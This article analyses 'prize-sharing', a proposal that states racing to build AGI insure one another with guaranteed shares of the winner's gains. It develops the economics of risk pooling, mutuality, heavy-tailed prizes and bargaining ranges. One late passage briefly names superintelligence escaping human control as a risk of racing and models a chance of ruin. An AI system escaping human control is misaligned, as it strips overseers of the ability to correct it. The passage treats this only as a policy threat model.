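# Pooling the risk of the AGI race: guaranteed shares in place of a chance at leadership

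## Guaranteed shares in place of a chance at AGI leadership

Prize-sharing is a proposed kind of agreement among states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Each state would give up part of its gains if it finished first, and in return would receive a fixed fraction of the gains if a rival did. The agreement would serve as mutual insurance in a race that some strategists expect to have a single winner. It requires no goodwill among the rivals, because each would sign out of self-interest, preferring a guaranteed share to a chance at nearly all the gains.

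### Why the first developer might take most of the gains

The expectation of a single winner depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs and criticises the reasoning of people who want their own country to race. On this reasoning, AGI systems could do most labour, including scientific research. Large numbers of them working together would speed up technological progress, including AI research itself, so a small lead might grow. Economic and technical superiority would then turn into military superiority. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a widely read 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. In the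 same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

A lead could also become permanent without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that countries with a temporary technological edge have often used it to seize land that they kept after losing the edge. Their example is Russia, whose territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. The first country to build industry in space could do something similar on a far larger scale and come to dwarf the others without making any of them poorer in absolute terms.

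None of this is settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would completely dominate the losers, and they think racing is so dangerous that it is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's. The case for prize-sharing instead starts from the assumption that the prize is large, and the question is whether the racers would still do better to divide it.

### The value of a gamble

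A state that races faces a no-deal lottery. With probability *p* it gets the winner's prize, and otherwise it gets the fallback payoff, which is whatever a state has left when another state wins. Discussions of the race often obscure this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for instance, present the racers' view as a table in which two states get 2 points each if both race and 3 each if both hold back. Only the ranking of those numbers matters for their purpose, but if the race has a single winner, neither state ends up with 2. One gets far more and the other far less, and the 2 is what the gamble is worth to each beforehand.

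How much a gamble is worth depends on how its holder feels about risk. The following example shows how to measure this, using figures from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. One household farms a hillside and another farms a valley. Wet years damage the valley crop, dry years damage the hillside crop, and the two are equally likely. Each year, the lucky household harvests 100 sacks of grain and the other harvests 25.

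Each household averages 62.5 sacks. But the sacks that keep a family fed matter more to it than the ones it sells for extras. A utility function accounts for this by giving a formula for how much an amount of resources is worth to its holder. Here the formula is the square root, so 100 sacks are worth 10, 25 sacks are worth 5, and an even chance of either has an expected utility of 7.5. The square root of 56.25 is also 7.5, so a household would value a guaranteed 56.25 sacks as much as the gamble. This sure amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. It is less than the 62.5-sack average because the household is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

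Suppose the two households agree to split the combined harvest equally every year. The total is always 125 sacks, so each always gets 62.5, with a utility of about 7.91. Both gain the equivalent of 6.25 sacks a year, although neither grows any more grain. The difficulty is that the agreement depends every autumn on the household with 100 sacks keeping its promise to hand over 37.5 of them.

### The proposal and its premises

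In the AGI race, states take the place of the households, and the gains from AGI take the place of the harvest. Before anyone knows who will win, the states form a pool, an agreement to combine uncertain payoffs and divide the total by a rule fixed in advance. Each state receives a share, a fixed fraction of the prize that the winner owes it, whoever wins. The fractions need not be equal, and a state with better odds could hold out for more. The deal must meet every state's participation constraint, which means each state must judge that it does at least as well inside the deal as outside it. Whether any such deal is better than racing for every state depends on six premises.

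1. *Racing is a lottery, with a wide gap between winning and losing.* If the runners-up would do well anyway, they have little to insure. If everybody already knows who will win, the leader has no reason to sign. And if the race ends in a catastrophe that strikes all the parties, no prize remains to divide, so a pool cannot cover that loss.

2. *States are averse to the risk.* A state that values ten times the resources exactly ten times as much does not mind the gamble. One such state might still insure a more cautious rival at a profit, but if every state is like this, sharing gains them nothing. A state that wants supremacy for its own sake may prefer the gamble outright.

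3. *The states roughly agree on the odds.* Each works out the smallest share it would accept from its own estimate of its chances. When two rivals both feel nearly certain of winning, those minimum shares can add up to more than the whole prize, and then no division satisfies both.

4. *A share can be defined and transferred.* If the parties cannot say what belongs to the prize, they cannot tell whether the winner has paid a fifth of it. Some of the prize may also resist division. A winner that hands over wealth but keeps overwhelming force has kept the means of taking the wealth back.

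5. *The winner will pay.* This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one party will later be able, and will want, to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. If rivals expect the winner to default, the guaranteed share is only another lottery ticket, and they will value it accordingly.

6. *The deal does not make the race worse.* The comparison with the households assumes that insurance leaves the weather alone. States, unlike farmers, influence the odds and the dangers. If a pool led them to develop AGI more recklessly, each could gain from the insurance and lose more than that from the added chance of disaster.

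Forethought assumes three of these conditions: that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage if there is no deal, that both sides dislike risk, and that they agree on each other's chances. It treats enforcement as the open problem and is "more hopeful than not" that a deal between great powers would be possible.

### From common benefit to insurance

Proposals to share the gains of advanced AI long predate the current version of the argument. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Parts of the insurance argument already appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter: compromise may be easier than it looks because people get less and less out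 of additional resources, and collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who will benefit from it most. According to the same summary, returns may diminish less steeply in future, for instance if resources can buy extra years of life, which would affect how risk-averse people are.

The term "insurance" came into use soon afterwards. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) observed that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will appear, or who will build it. They argued that because most actors value additional wealth less the more they have, they would generally gain from an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributed some of the proceeds. They extended the point to power, suggesting that most people would much rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of controlling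 ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also argued that fairness requires sharing the benefits of AI with everyone exposed to the danger from its development, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it. Other proposals from these years addressed companies, such as the windfall clause, a pledge by AI developers to give away a portion of any extreme profits.

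In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse applied the insurance argument to the United States and China. They wrote that the two countries could in principle bind themselves to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them wins, because each prefers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper on preparing for rapid AI progress. It is an example of an opportunity that disappears if governments put off every hard question until they have superintelligent advisers, because by then one side will know it has won.

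Forethought's March 2026 paper developed that paragraph into a detailed case. It models how much each power would need to be offered and argues that the gains from a deal tend to shrink as the outcome becomes clearer. Moorhouse appears to have written this paper too, since its announcement, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), appeared under both Moorhouse's forum handle and the organisation's name. The paper opens with two scenarios for the near future. In one, the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources while neither knows who would otherwise dominate. In the other, they make no such agreement, one of them pulls ahead, and by then it is too late to negotiate. The paper also covers private deals, such as wagers between individuals over the size of their future wealth. It rates sharing between major powers as the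 most promising kind of early deal, but also the least tractable.

### Buyouts, aid and bans

A pool differs from a buyout, in which a state accepts a fixed sum to stay out of the race. The payer in a buyout has to check that the recipient has stopped developing AI, whereas the members of a pool may all continue, because payments depend on the outcome of the race rather than on their conduct. Buyouts can also be too expensive. In Forethought's illustration, each power holds 10 units of resources today and values an even chance at the prize at 100, so neither could buy the other out with everything it now owns. A payer could promise a larger sum out of its future winnings, but that promise would be as hard to enforce as a share, and the recipient would gain nothing extra if the prize turned out to be enormous.

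Foreign aid differs from a guaranteed share because the winner alone decides whether to give it, and does so after the race. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its national income would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life, and they argue that the important thing is for such a state to give something. Losers of the race might live well on that aid, but they would have no claim to it, and the donor could stop at any time. A state that counts on a generous winner also has a higher fallback payoff, and so less reason to insure against losing by joining a pool.

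States could ban superintelligence instead of agreeing to share the gains from it. In September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to adopt a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. A reader's reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly argued that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. Another reply proposed that the two countries jointly build a single "consensus" system, which would leave no winner to owe the other a share. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Measures like these change who leads and when, while a pool changes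 how much the leader keeps, so states could in principle adopt both.

### Government positions as of December 2026

As of December 2026, no government was known to have proposed a pool of this kind. Recent diplomacy between the two leading AI powers has dealt with communication and military control. At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). The talks were to cover benefits as well as risks, but the announcement did not mention sharing the benefits. China's state news agency described the purpose of the talks as an exchange of views (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to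 Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), though neither side explained how that would work.

World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building in the week of the Washington summit, according to the summary in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Capacity-building comes closest to a transfer, but it means helping other countries develop and use their own AI, and gives them no claim on what the winner of a race would gain.

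## Why pooling benefits parties that dislike risk

### Jensen's inequality

The two farming households gained from splitting their harvests because each had a concave utility function, meaning one in which each extra sack is worth less than the last. A theorem called Jensen's inequality covers every such case. Let *R* be an uncertain amount of resources, E[*R*] its average, and *u* a concave utility function. Then

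*u*(E[*R*]) > E[*u*(*R*)]

In words, the utility of the average amount is higher than the average utility of the uncertain amount.

This is because the curve of *u* bends downwards, so a straight line that touches it at the average lies above it everywhere else. For a household with square-root utility and an average harvest of 62.5 sacks, the line reaches 10.28 at 100 sacks and 5.53 at 25, while the true utilities there are 10 and 5. The two heights on the line average 7.91, which is the utility of 62.5 sacks. The true utilities are both lower, so their average is also lower, at 7.5.

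A pool exploits this gap by making extreme harvests rarer or milder while leaving each member's average harvest unchanged. The households' luck offset perfectly, but pooling also helps if their harvests are independent, each with an even chance of 100 or 25 sacks. An equal split then gives each household 100 sacks in a quarter of years, 25 in another quarter and 62.5 in the rest. That is worth a guaranteed 59.3 sacks, compared with 56.25 for a household on its own. Splitting the harvests would gain nothing only if they always rose and fell together.

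Forethought states that whenever risk-averse parties face risks that are not perfectly correlated, some sharing deal benefits all of them. Bourlès and Henriet (2011) state in *Risk-sharing Contracts with Asymmetric Information* that if the parties also face the same probabilities, an equal split is the best deal, even when their risks are not independent. They add in a footnote that this holds only for risks with a finite average, which matters if the prize could be astronomically large.

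### The mutuality principle

An equal split is one of many efficient divisions. A division is efficient if no other would make one member better off without making another worse off. Borch's *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962) analysed how insurance companies could reach such a division by trading parts of their portfolios. The result applies to any group that shares an uncertain total.

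In a wet year without a deal, the hillside household has 100 sacks and the valley household has 25. One more sack would add about 0.05 to the hillside household's utility and 0.1 to the valley household's. In a dry year these figures are reversed. So if the hillside household gives up a sack in wet years and receives one in dry years, both households gain. They can keep finding trades that benefit both until the ratio between their marginal utilities, the values they place on one more sack, is the same in wet and dry years.

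Borch's theorem turns this into an exact condition. In the version given by Pazdera, Schumacher and Werker (2013), in *Intra-group Risk Sharing under Financial Fairness*, a division among *n* risk-averse members is efficient exactly when there are positive constants *c*₁ to *c*ₙ such that, in every outcome,

*c*₁*u*₁′(*y*₁) = *c*₂*u*₂′(*y*₂) = … = *c*ₙ*u*ₙ′(*y*ₙ)

Here *y*₁ is the first member's payoff and *u*₁′(*y*₁) is its marginal utility at that payoff.

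If the constants are fixed and the members have a total of *x* to divide, only one set of payoffs can satisfy the condition. Raising one member's payoff lowers that member's marginal utility, so everyone else's payoff must also rise to keep the terms equal, and the payoffs would then add up to more than *x*. Each member's payoff therefore depends only on the total, not on who brought what to the pool. Economists call this the mutuality principle.

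The principle implies that if the prize in a race for AGI is the same size whoever wins, an efficient agreement among risk-averse states pays each of them a fixed amount whoever wins, with no bonus for winning. The winner might need a bonus for other reasons, for example to persuade it to pay the rest, but insurance alone gives no reason for one. The theorem does not fix the constants that determine the size of each state's share. Borch concluded that the participants have to negotiate to reach an efficient division, and that this negotiation is best analysed as a cooperative game among all of them.

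The theorem also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, considered this reasonable for reinsurers, who trade in good faith and hide nothing from each other. It is less reasonable for states in an arms race, which keep many secrets. Bourlès and Henriet show that the mutuality principle can fail when members know their own odds but not each other's. If the odds differ enough, members with poor prospects are tempted to claim good ones. The best workable contract deters this by giving less to a member that claimed good odds and then did badly, so every member still bears some of its own risk.

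Risk aversion is just as essential. In *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024) call a division a "jackpot allocation" when one party takes everything and the others get nothing, which is roughly what an AGI race produces. They prove that when all the parties are risk-seeking and nobody can fall below zero, every efficient division has this form. For example, ten risk-seeking parties who each held a tenth of a fixed prize would all prefer a one-in-ten chance of winning the whole prize. If all the parties are risk-averse, their payoffs under an efficient division rise and fall together with the total. In a mixed group, the risk-averse members' payoffs still rise and fall with one another, but not necessarily with the total.

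### Ten states and one winner

Ordinary insurers need many customers because their customers' risks are largely independent. If *n* households with independent harvests split the total equally, each household's share has a standard deviation of 37.5 sacks divided by the square root of *n*. That is 26.5 sacks for two households and 3.75 for a hundred, and it never reaches zero. In a race with one winner, a handful of states can reduce the variation to zero by pooling, which an insurer cannot do even with a million customers, because one state's win is the others' loss and the total does not change.

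Suppose exactly one of ten states will win 10,000 units, each has a 10% chance of being the winner, and the losers are left with 1 unit each. Together they always have 10,009 units, so an equal share is about 1,001, and the winner pays 999.9 units to each of the others. If the ten instead held independent lottery tickets with the same odds, there would be a 35% chance that nobody won and the pool had almost nothing to divide.

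How much a state gains from pooling depends on its utility function. With logarithmic utility, a state values resources by their order of magnitude, so 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. Racing, which offers a 10% chance of 10,000 units and otherwise 1 unit, then has an expected utility of 0.4, the same as a guaranteed 10^0.4, or about 2.5 units. With square-root utility, the expected utility is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, so racing is worth 10.9², or about 119 units. With linear utility, racing is worth its average of 1,001 units, which is also the size of the equal share. The equal share is therefore about 400 times what racing is worth to a state with logarithmic utility and about eight times what it is worth to one with square-root utility, while a state with linear utility gains nothing from pooling. Real states may not fit any of these functions.

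Pooling removes all the uncertainty only if every possible winner joins. The table shows each member's certainty equivalent when only some of the ten parties pool their payoffs.

| States in the pool | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pool) | 2.5 | 119 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 223 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 45 | 523 | 1,001 |
| 9 | 551 | 907 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

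Even a pool of two helps both members. But for states with logarithmic utility, adding the tenth member nearly doubles the value of the deal, because a pool of nine still has a 10% chance of leaving each member with 1 unit. A pool of two would remove that risk if only those two states had any chance of winning.

The total might also depend on who wins, if some states would get more value from AGI than others. Suppose that five of the ten would win a prize of only 6,000. An equal share would then be 1,001 or 601 units, depending on the winner. Each state would still face some uncertainty, but it is mild compared with that of a gamble between 10,000 and 1.

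### When nobody knows the size of the prize

A pool cannot remove aggregate risk, which is uncertainty about the total to be divided. Bourlès and Henriet point out that risk-sharing agreements differ from commercial insurance in this respect. An insurance company has outside capital, so its premiums and payouts need to balance only on average. The members of a pool have only what they jointly own, so their payouts must add up to the available total in every outcome. Since no outsider has resources on the scale of the gains from AGI, the states in a pool would have to bear the aggregate risk themselves.

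The parties could still decide who bears most of the risk. In an example from Forethought, two people each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values his gamble between 100 and 10 at only 31.6 units. Annie has linear utility, so she values hers at its average of 55. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large and she will pay him 8 if it is small. Bob now gets 70 or 18, which he values at 35.5, and Annie gets 130 or 2, which she values at 66. Bob's average drops from 55 to 44 units, and the 11-unit difference is the premium he pays for insurance.

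Borch observes that, in principle, a member with linear utility should take on all of the risk. Annie cannot take on all of it, because she has only 10 units to give when the total is small. A state in a pool would face the same limit, because it could compensate the others for a disappointing prize only from its own share of that prize and whatever else it owned.

When every member dislikes risk to some degree, they divide the total risk according to their risk tolerance, which is marginal utility divided by the rate at which it falls. A state with *r* units has a risk tolerance of *r* if its utility is logarithmic and 2*r* if it is the square root. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate* (Aase, 2008) shows that when the total in an efficient pool grows by one unit, each member receives a fraction of that unit equal to its own risk tolerance divided by the sum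 of everyone's. Aase traces a closely related formula to the economist Robert Wilson's work on syndicates, groups that share an uncertain payoff. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) had shown in a special case that such a group acts like a single individual whose attitude to risk combines those of its members. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) later corrected Wilson's main result for members with different beliefs, showing that linear sharing rules are sufficient for a syndicate to exist but not necessary.

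Small differences in risk tolerance can have large effects on how a pool divides the prize. For example, suppose a cautious state with logarithmic utility and a bolder one with square-root utility agree to receive 100 units each if the prize is 200. By Aase's rule, the bolder state gets two thirds of the next unit. Borch's condition then fixes the payoffs for every other prize size. If the prize is only 20 units, the cautious state gets 17.1 and the bolder state gets 2.9. If the prize is 20,000, the cautious state gets 1,365 and the bolder state gets 18,635, so the bolder state gives up most of a small prize in exchange for most of a large one.

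Such a contract would be hard to write and harder to verify. Fixed fractions are much simpler, and in one important case they are also efficient. Aase shows that if all members have a power utility function with the same exponent, or if all have plain logarithmic utility, an efficient division gives each member the same fraction whatever the total. So if the states in a race are equally averse to risk in this sense, fixed shares are efficient. If they differ, fixed shares can still make everyone better off than racing, but they miss some of the possible gains.

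### A share compared with a fixed payment

A state could instead ask for a fixed sum, payable by whoever wins. To compare the two, suppose the prize is *V*, losers get nothing, and a state's utility function is *x*^(1−*g*), where *g* is between 0 and 1 and measures risk aversion. Utility is linear at *g* = 0 and is the square root of *x* at *g* = 0.5.

If the state races with a probability *p* of winning, its expected utility is *p* × *V*^(1−*g*). If it is guaranteed a share *s*, its utility is (*sV*)^(1−*g*), which equals *s*^(1−*g*) × *V*^(1−*g*). The prize appears in both expressions as the same factor and cancels out. The share is at least as good as racing when *s*^(1−*g*) is at least *p*, so the smallest acceptable share is

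*s* = *p*^(1/(1−*g*))

When *g* = 0.5, a party values a 10% chance of winning as much as a guaranteed share of 0.1², or 1%, of the prize, whatever the prize's size. The equivalent fixed sum grows with the prize, from 100 units for a prize of 10,000 to 100,000 units for a prize of 10 million.

If everyone knew the size of the prize, the states could write down either 1% or 100 units with the same result. But suppose the prize is equally likely to be 10,000 or 10 million units. A 1% share still matches racing in both cases. A fixed sum has to match racing on average, which takes about 26,600 units, and the winner could not pay that if the prize turned out to be 10,000. A share can never exceed the prize, and it divides the aggregate risk between both sides, whereas a fixed sum leaves all of it with the winner, which by Borch's reasoning is efficient only if the winner does not mind risk.

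The cancellation is exact only if losers get nothing. If they keep 1 unit, as in the ten-state example, the smallest acceptable share is 1.19% of a prize of 10,000 and 1.006% of a prize of 10 million, so the formula is a close approximation for large prizes. With the same fallback payoff of 1, a state with logarithmic utility, by contrast, would accept 2.5 units in place of a 10% chance at 10,000, and only 5 units in place of a 10% chance at 10 million. Its minimum share shrinks towards zero as the prize grows, and a modest fixed sum would satisfy it almost as well as a share. Shares therefore benefit states most when they still care a good deal about the difference between an enormous prize and a large one.

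### Prizes with no finite average

Some gambles have no finite average. The oldest example is the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible payout adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. Statisticians often describe such risks with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding the minimum by a factor of *k* is 1/*k*^α. If the tail parameter α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

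The gains from AGI might have a distribution of this kind. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, list many data sets that such models fit best and cite one analysis that found α below 1 for the financial returns from some technological innovations. They caution that nobody can be certain any real data come from such a distribution. The resources a civilisation can reach are presumably finite, so the average gain would be finite too, but it would depend heavily on an upper limit that nobody knows.

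Jensen's inequality compares a gamble with its average, so an infinite average is a problem for it. The minimum-share formula avoids this problem because it compares the share with racing at one prize size at a time. For the state with a 10% chance and *g* = 0.5, a 2% share is better than racing whether the prize is 10,000, 10 million or any other size. The state does not need to know how likely each size is, so the average does not need to be finite.

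Fixed payments are less robust than shares. If the prize is at least 10,000 units and follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, its average is infinite. The average of its square root is about 267, however, so the same state would accept a fixed sum of about 711 units in place of racing. If α is 0.5 or less, even the average of the square root is infinite, and no fixed sum is large enough to replace racing. A 1% share is still worth as much to the state as racing, whatever the size of the prize.

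Some research on extreme risks seems to contradict the case for pooling. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, showed that diversification increases risk when tails are extremely heavy, but still reduces it when they are moderately heavy. Ibragimov and Walden describe the affected risks as those with an infinite average and no upper limit. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), also by Chen, Embrechts and Wang, proved the stronger result that, for independent Pareto losses with an infinite average, a weighted average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold.

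Suppose two parties each face an independent loss of at least 1 unit, with α = 0.5. Alone, each has a 1% chance of losing more than 10,000. If they split their losses equally, each will lose more than 10,000 whenever either original loss is above 20,000, which has a 1.4% chance of happening. The tail is so heavy that losses twice as large are almost as common, so halving each loss doesn't make up for being exposed to two of them. In the market that Chen, Embrechts and Wang model, holders of such losses therefore refuse to share them and at most swap one whole loss for another. If the losses have a finite average, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports, the same kind of market can settle on proportional sharing.

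These results concern losses, but the AGI prize is a gain. The mathematics is the same, but for profits, a higher chance of exceeding any given threshold is an advantage. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading holdings over independent profits of this kind is better for anyone who prefers more to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

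The results also mostly assume that the risks are independent, or related only in limited ways. When two households pool independent losses, each takes on part of the other's loss. States in a race with one winner have only one prize to share, so pooling changes only how it is divided. Chen, Hu and colleagues cover this case too, with a theorem about profits that each arise only if some triggering event occurs. The events must be equally likely and independent of the size of the profits, but they can depend on each other in any way, so they could be ten states' victories in a race that only one can win.

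Suppose the ten states compete for a prize of at least 10,000 units, with α = 0.5, and losers get nothing. A state that races has a 1% chance of ending up with more than a million units, because it has a 10% chance of winning and the prize has a 10% chance of being large enough. A state with a 10% share needs a prize of more than 10 million, which has a 3.2% chance. The share is also more likely than racing to exceed any other threshold. At α = 2, where the tail is thinner, racing is ten times as likely as the share to yield more than a million units, so the case for sharing again depends on risk aversion.

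At any known prize size, a state with linear utility is indifferent between a 10% share and a 10% chance of winning, yet over all possible sizes together, the share gives it a better distribution of outcomes. Both statements can be true because the two options have infinite expected value over all sizes, so expected value cannot rank them. Chen, Hu and colleagues warn that notions of risk aversion based on expected utility may not behave well in such cases. It would therefore be unwise to tell governments that a heavy tail makes sharing attractive even to states that do not mind risk. The comparison at each prize size is a safer argument because it requires risk aversion but no assumption about the tail.

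The research on losses bears on whether a pool should cover the costs of AI accidents as well as the gains from AGI. According to studies cited by Chen, Embrechts and Wang, losses from nuclear power accidents and from cyber incidents both have α between 0.6 and 0.7. If AI accidents in different countries were independent and had tails like these, splitting the damage equally would increase each member's chance of a very large loss. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) lists several other families of distributions for which pooling has this effect, and *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) extends the result to some losses that are not independent. Chen, Embrechts and Wang find a similar preference for keeping losses separate even when the damage is capped, if the cap is high enough. States with reason to fear such accidents would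 do better to share the gains from AGI and leave the damage out of the agreement.

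## How large a share each state would need

A state would accept no less in place of racing than the certainty equivalent of its no-deal lottery, since any smaller share would violate its participation constraint. In the farming example, each household valued its uncertain harvest at 56.25 sacks, and together they always bring in 125. So the hillside household would accept 56.25 sacks or more, and the valley household would let it have up to 68.75. The divisions between those figures form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to no deal. The surplus is what remains of the total after every party has received its minimum, here 12.5 sacks.

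A deal is possible only if the smallest shares the states would accept add up to less than the total. Whether they do depends on each state's chance of winning the race to build AGI, its attitude to risk, and what it would lose from the race itself.

### Two powers and a prize of 10,000

Forethought works out the minimums for the United States and China in a race that leaves the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both powers have logarithmic utility, so winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, as in the ten-state example. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, its expected utility from racing is 4*p*, and China's is 4(1 − *p*). Converting these back into resources gives the two certainty equivalents:

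United States: 10^(4*p*)

China: 10^(4(1 − *p*))

At even odds, both minimums are 10², or 100 units, which is 1% of the prize. Both powers would therefore accept any division from 1–99 to 99–1. The table gives the minimums for other odds. Like Forethought, it ignores the loser's single unit and counts the total as 10,000.

| US chance of winning | US minimum (units) | China's minimum (units) | Surplus (share of total) |
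|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

As the odds become more uneven, the surplus shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. Each 25-percentage-point increase in a power's chance multiplies its minimum by ten, so most of the increase in units comes when that power is already the clear favourite. The underdog's minimum also falls, but by at most 99 units in all, which offsets little of the favourite's increase. Some deal remains possible at any odds short of certainty, but if the odds favoured the United States 99 to 1, it would insist on about 91% of the prize and China would settle for about 0.01%.

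An even split would give each power 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. The United States prefers that to racing as long as 4*p* is below 3.7, which means its chance of winning, *p*, is below about 0.92. By the same calculation, China prefers the split as long as *p* is above about 0.08. Both would therefore accept equal shares even if one were nine times as likely to win as the other.

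### How much depends on the logarithm

In this model, even a favourite with a 90% chance of nearly everything would sign away half of it. This is because utility is logarithmic, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The favourite therefore cares much more about avoiding being left with 1 unit than about whether it gets half the prize or all of it.

Under square-root utility, which is less averse to risk, the surplus is smaller. Racing has an expected utility of 100*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 99*p*, and its certainty equivalent is the square of that. At even odds each power needs 2,550 units, about 26% of the prize, so the surplus is 49%. At *p* = 0.9 the favourite needs 81% and the surplus is about 18%. Once one side's chance of winning passes about 0.70, it does better by racing than by accepting an even split. With linear utility, as before, pooling gains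 nothing.

The result also depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 units, a hundred times the 10 units that Forethought assumes each power holds today, a power with logarithmic utility would value an even chance of winning as much as a guaranteed 3,162 units. The surplus would then drop from 98% to 42.5% of the 11,000 units available. This case deserves some weight because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

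Neither utility function is based on evidence about how governments value resources. The choice between them determines whether an even split would satisfy a strong favourite, but not whether some deal exists.

### The costs of racing

In Forethought's model, the same total is available whether the powers race or pool, so the entire gain from a deal comes from insurance. Real contests use up some of what the parties are fighting over, and Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that this loss alone is enough to create a bargaining range.

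Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. Two states, A and B, dispute something they could divide, such as territory. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability *p* and B takes all of it otherwise, but fighting costs A an amount *c*ᴬ and costs B an amount *c*ᴮ, both measured as fractions of what is at stake. If neither minds risk, war is worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful settlement that gives A a fraction between

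*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ

The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so it exists however small those costs are. In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so in whole dollars, every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off. Risk aversion widens the range further, and if both sides are risk-averse, it exists even when fighting is free, as it is in Forethought's model.

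The costs of war can leave room for a settlement even when both states are mildly risk-seeking. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture on Fearon's model, gives one state a 40% chance of victory and its rival 60%, with a cost of 0.2 to each. If both are risk-neutral, they would accept any settlement that gives the first state between 20% and 60% of what is at stake. If both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of their share, the range widens to between 4% and 84%. If both are somewhat risk-seeking, with utility equal to their share raised to the power 1.5, it narrows to between 34% and 46%, and with an exponent of 2 no settlement is acceptable to both.

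*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names three dangers that the United States would face by racing for AGI: it could lose, it could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or superintelligence could escape human control. The no-deal lottery already includes the danger of losing. The other two dangers reduce what the race is worth to both sides, as the costs of war do in Fearon's model.

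Take the danger of losing control. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of ruin, which leaves everybody with nothing, and pooling carries only a 5% chance. A risk-neutral state with even odds gets the prize with probability 0.8 × 0.5, so racing is worth 40% of the prize to it. A share *s* is worth 0.95*s*, since the state collects it only if ruin does not occur. The smallest acceptable share is therefore 0.40/0.95, or about 42%. Two such states need 84% between them, so they can agree although neither minds risk. More generally, if *r* is the chance of ruin from racing and *q* is the chance from pooling, a risk-neutral state needs a share of

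*p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)

This surplus stays the same however lopsided the odds, whereas the gain from insurance shrinks. A favourite with a 90% chance would need 76% and its rival 8%, which again leaves 16%. Risk aversion increases the surplus. With square-root utility, a state with even odds would accept 18%, compared with 25% if pooling left the risk unchanged.

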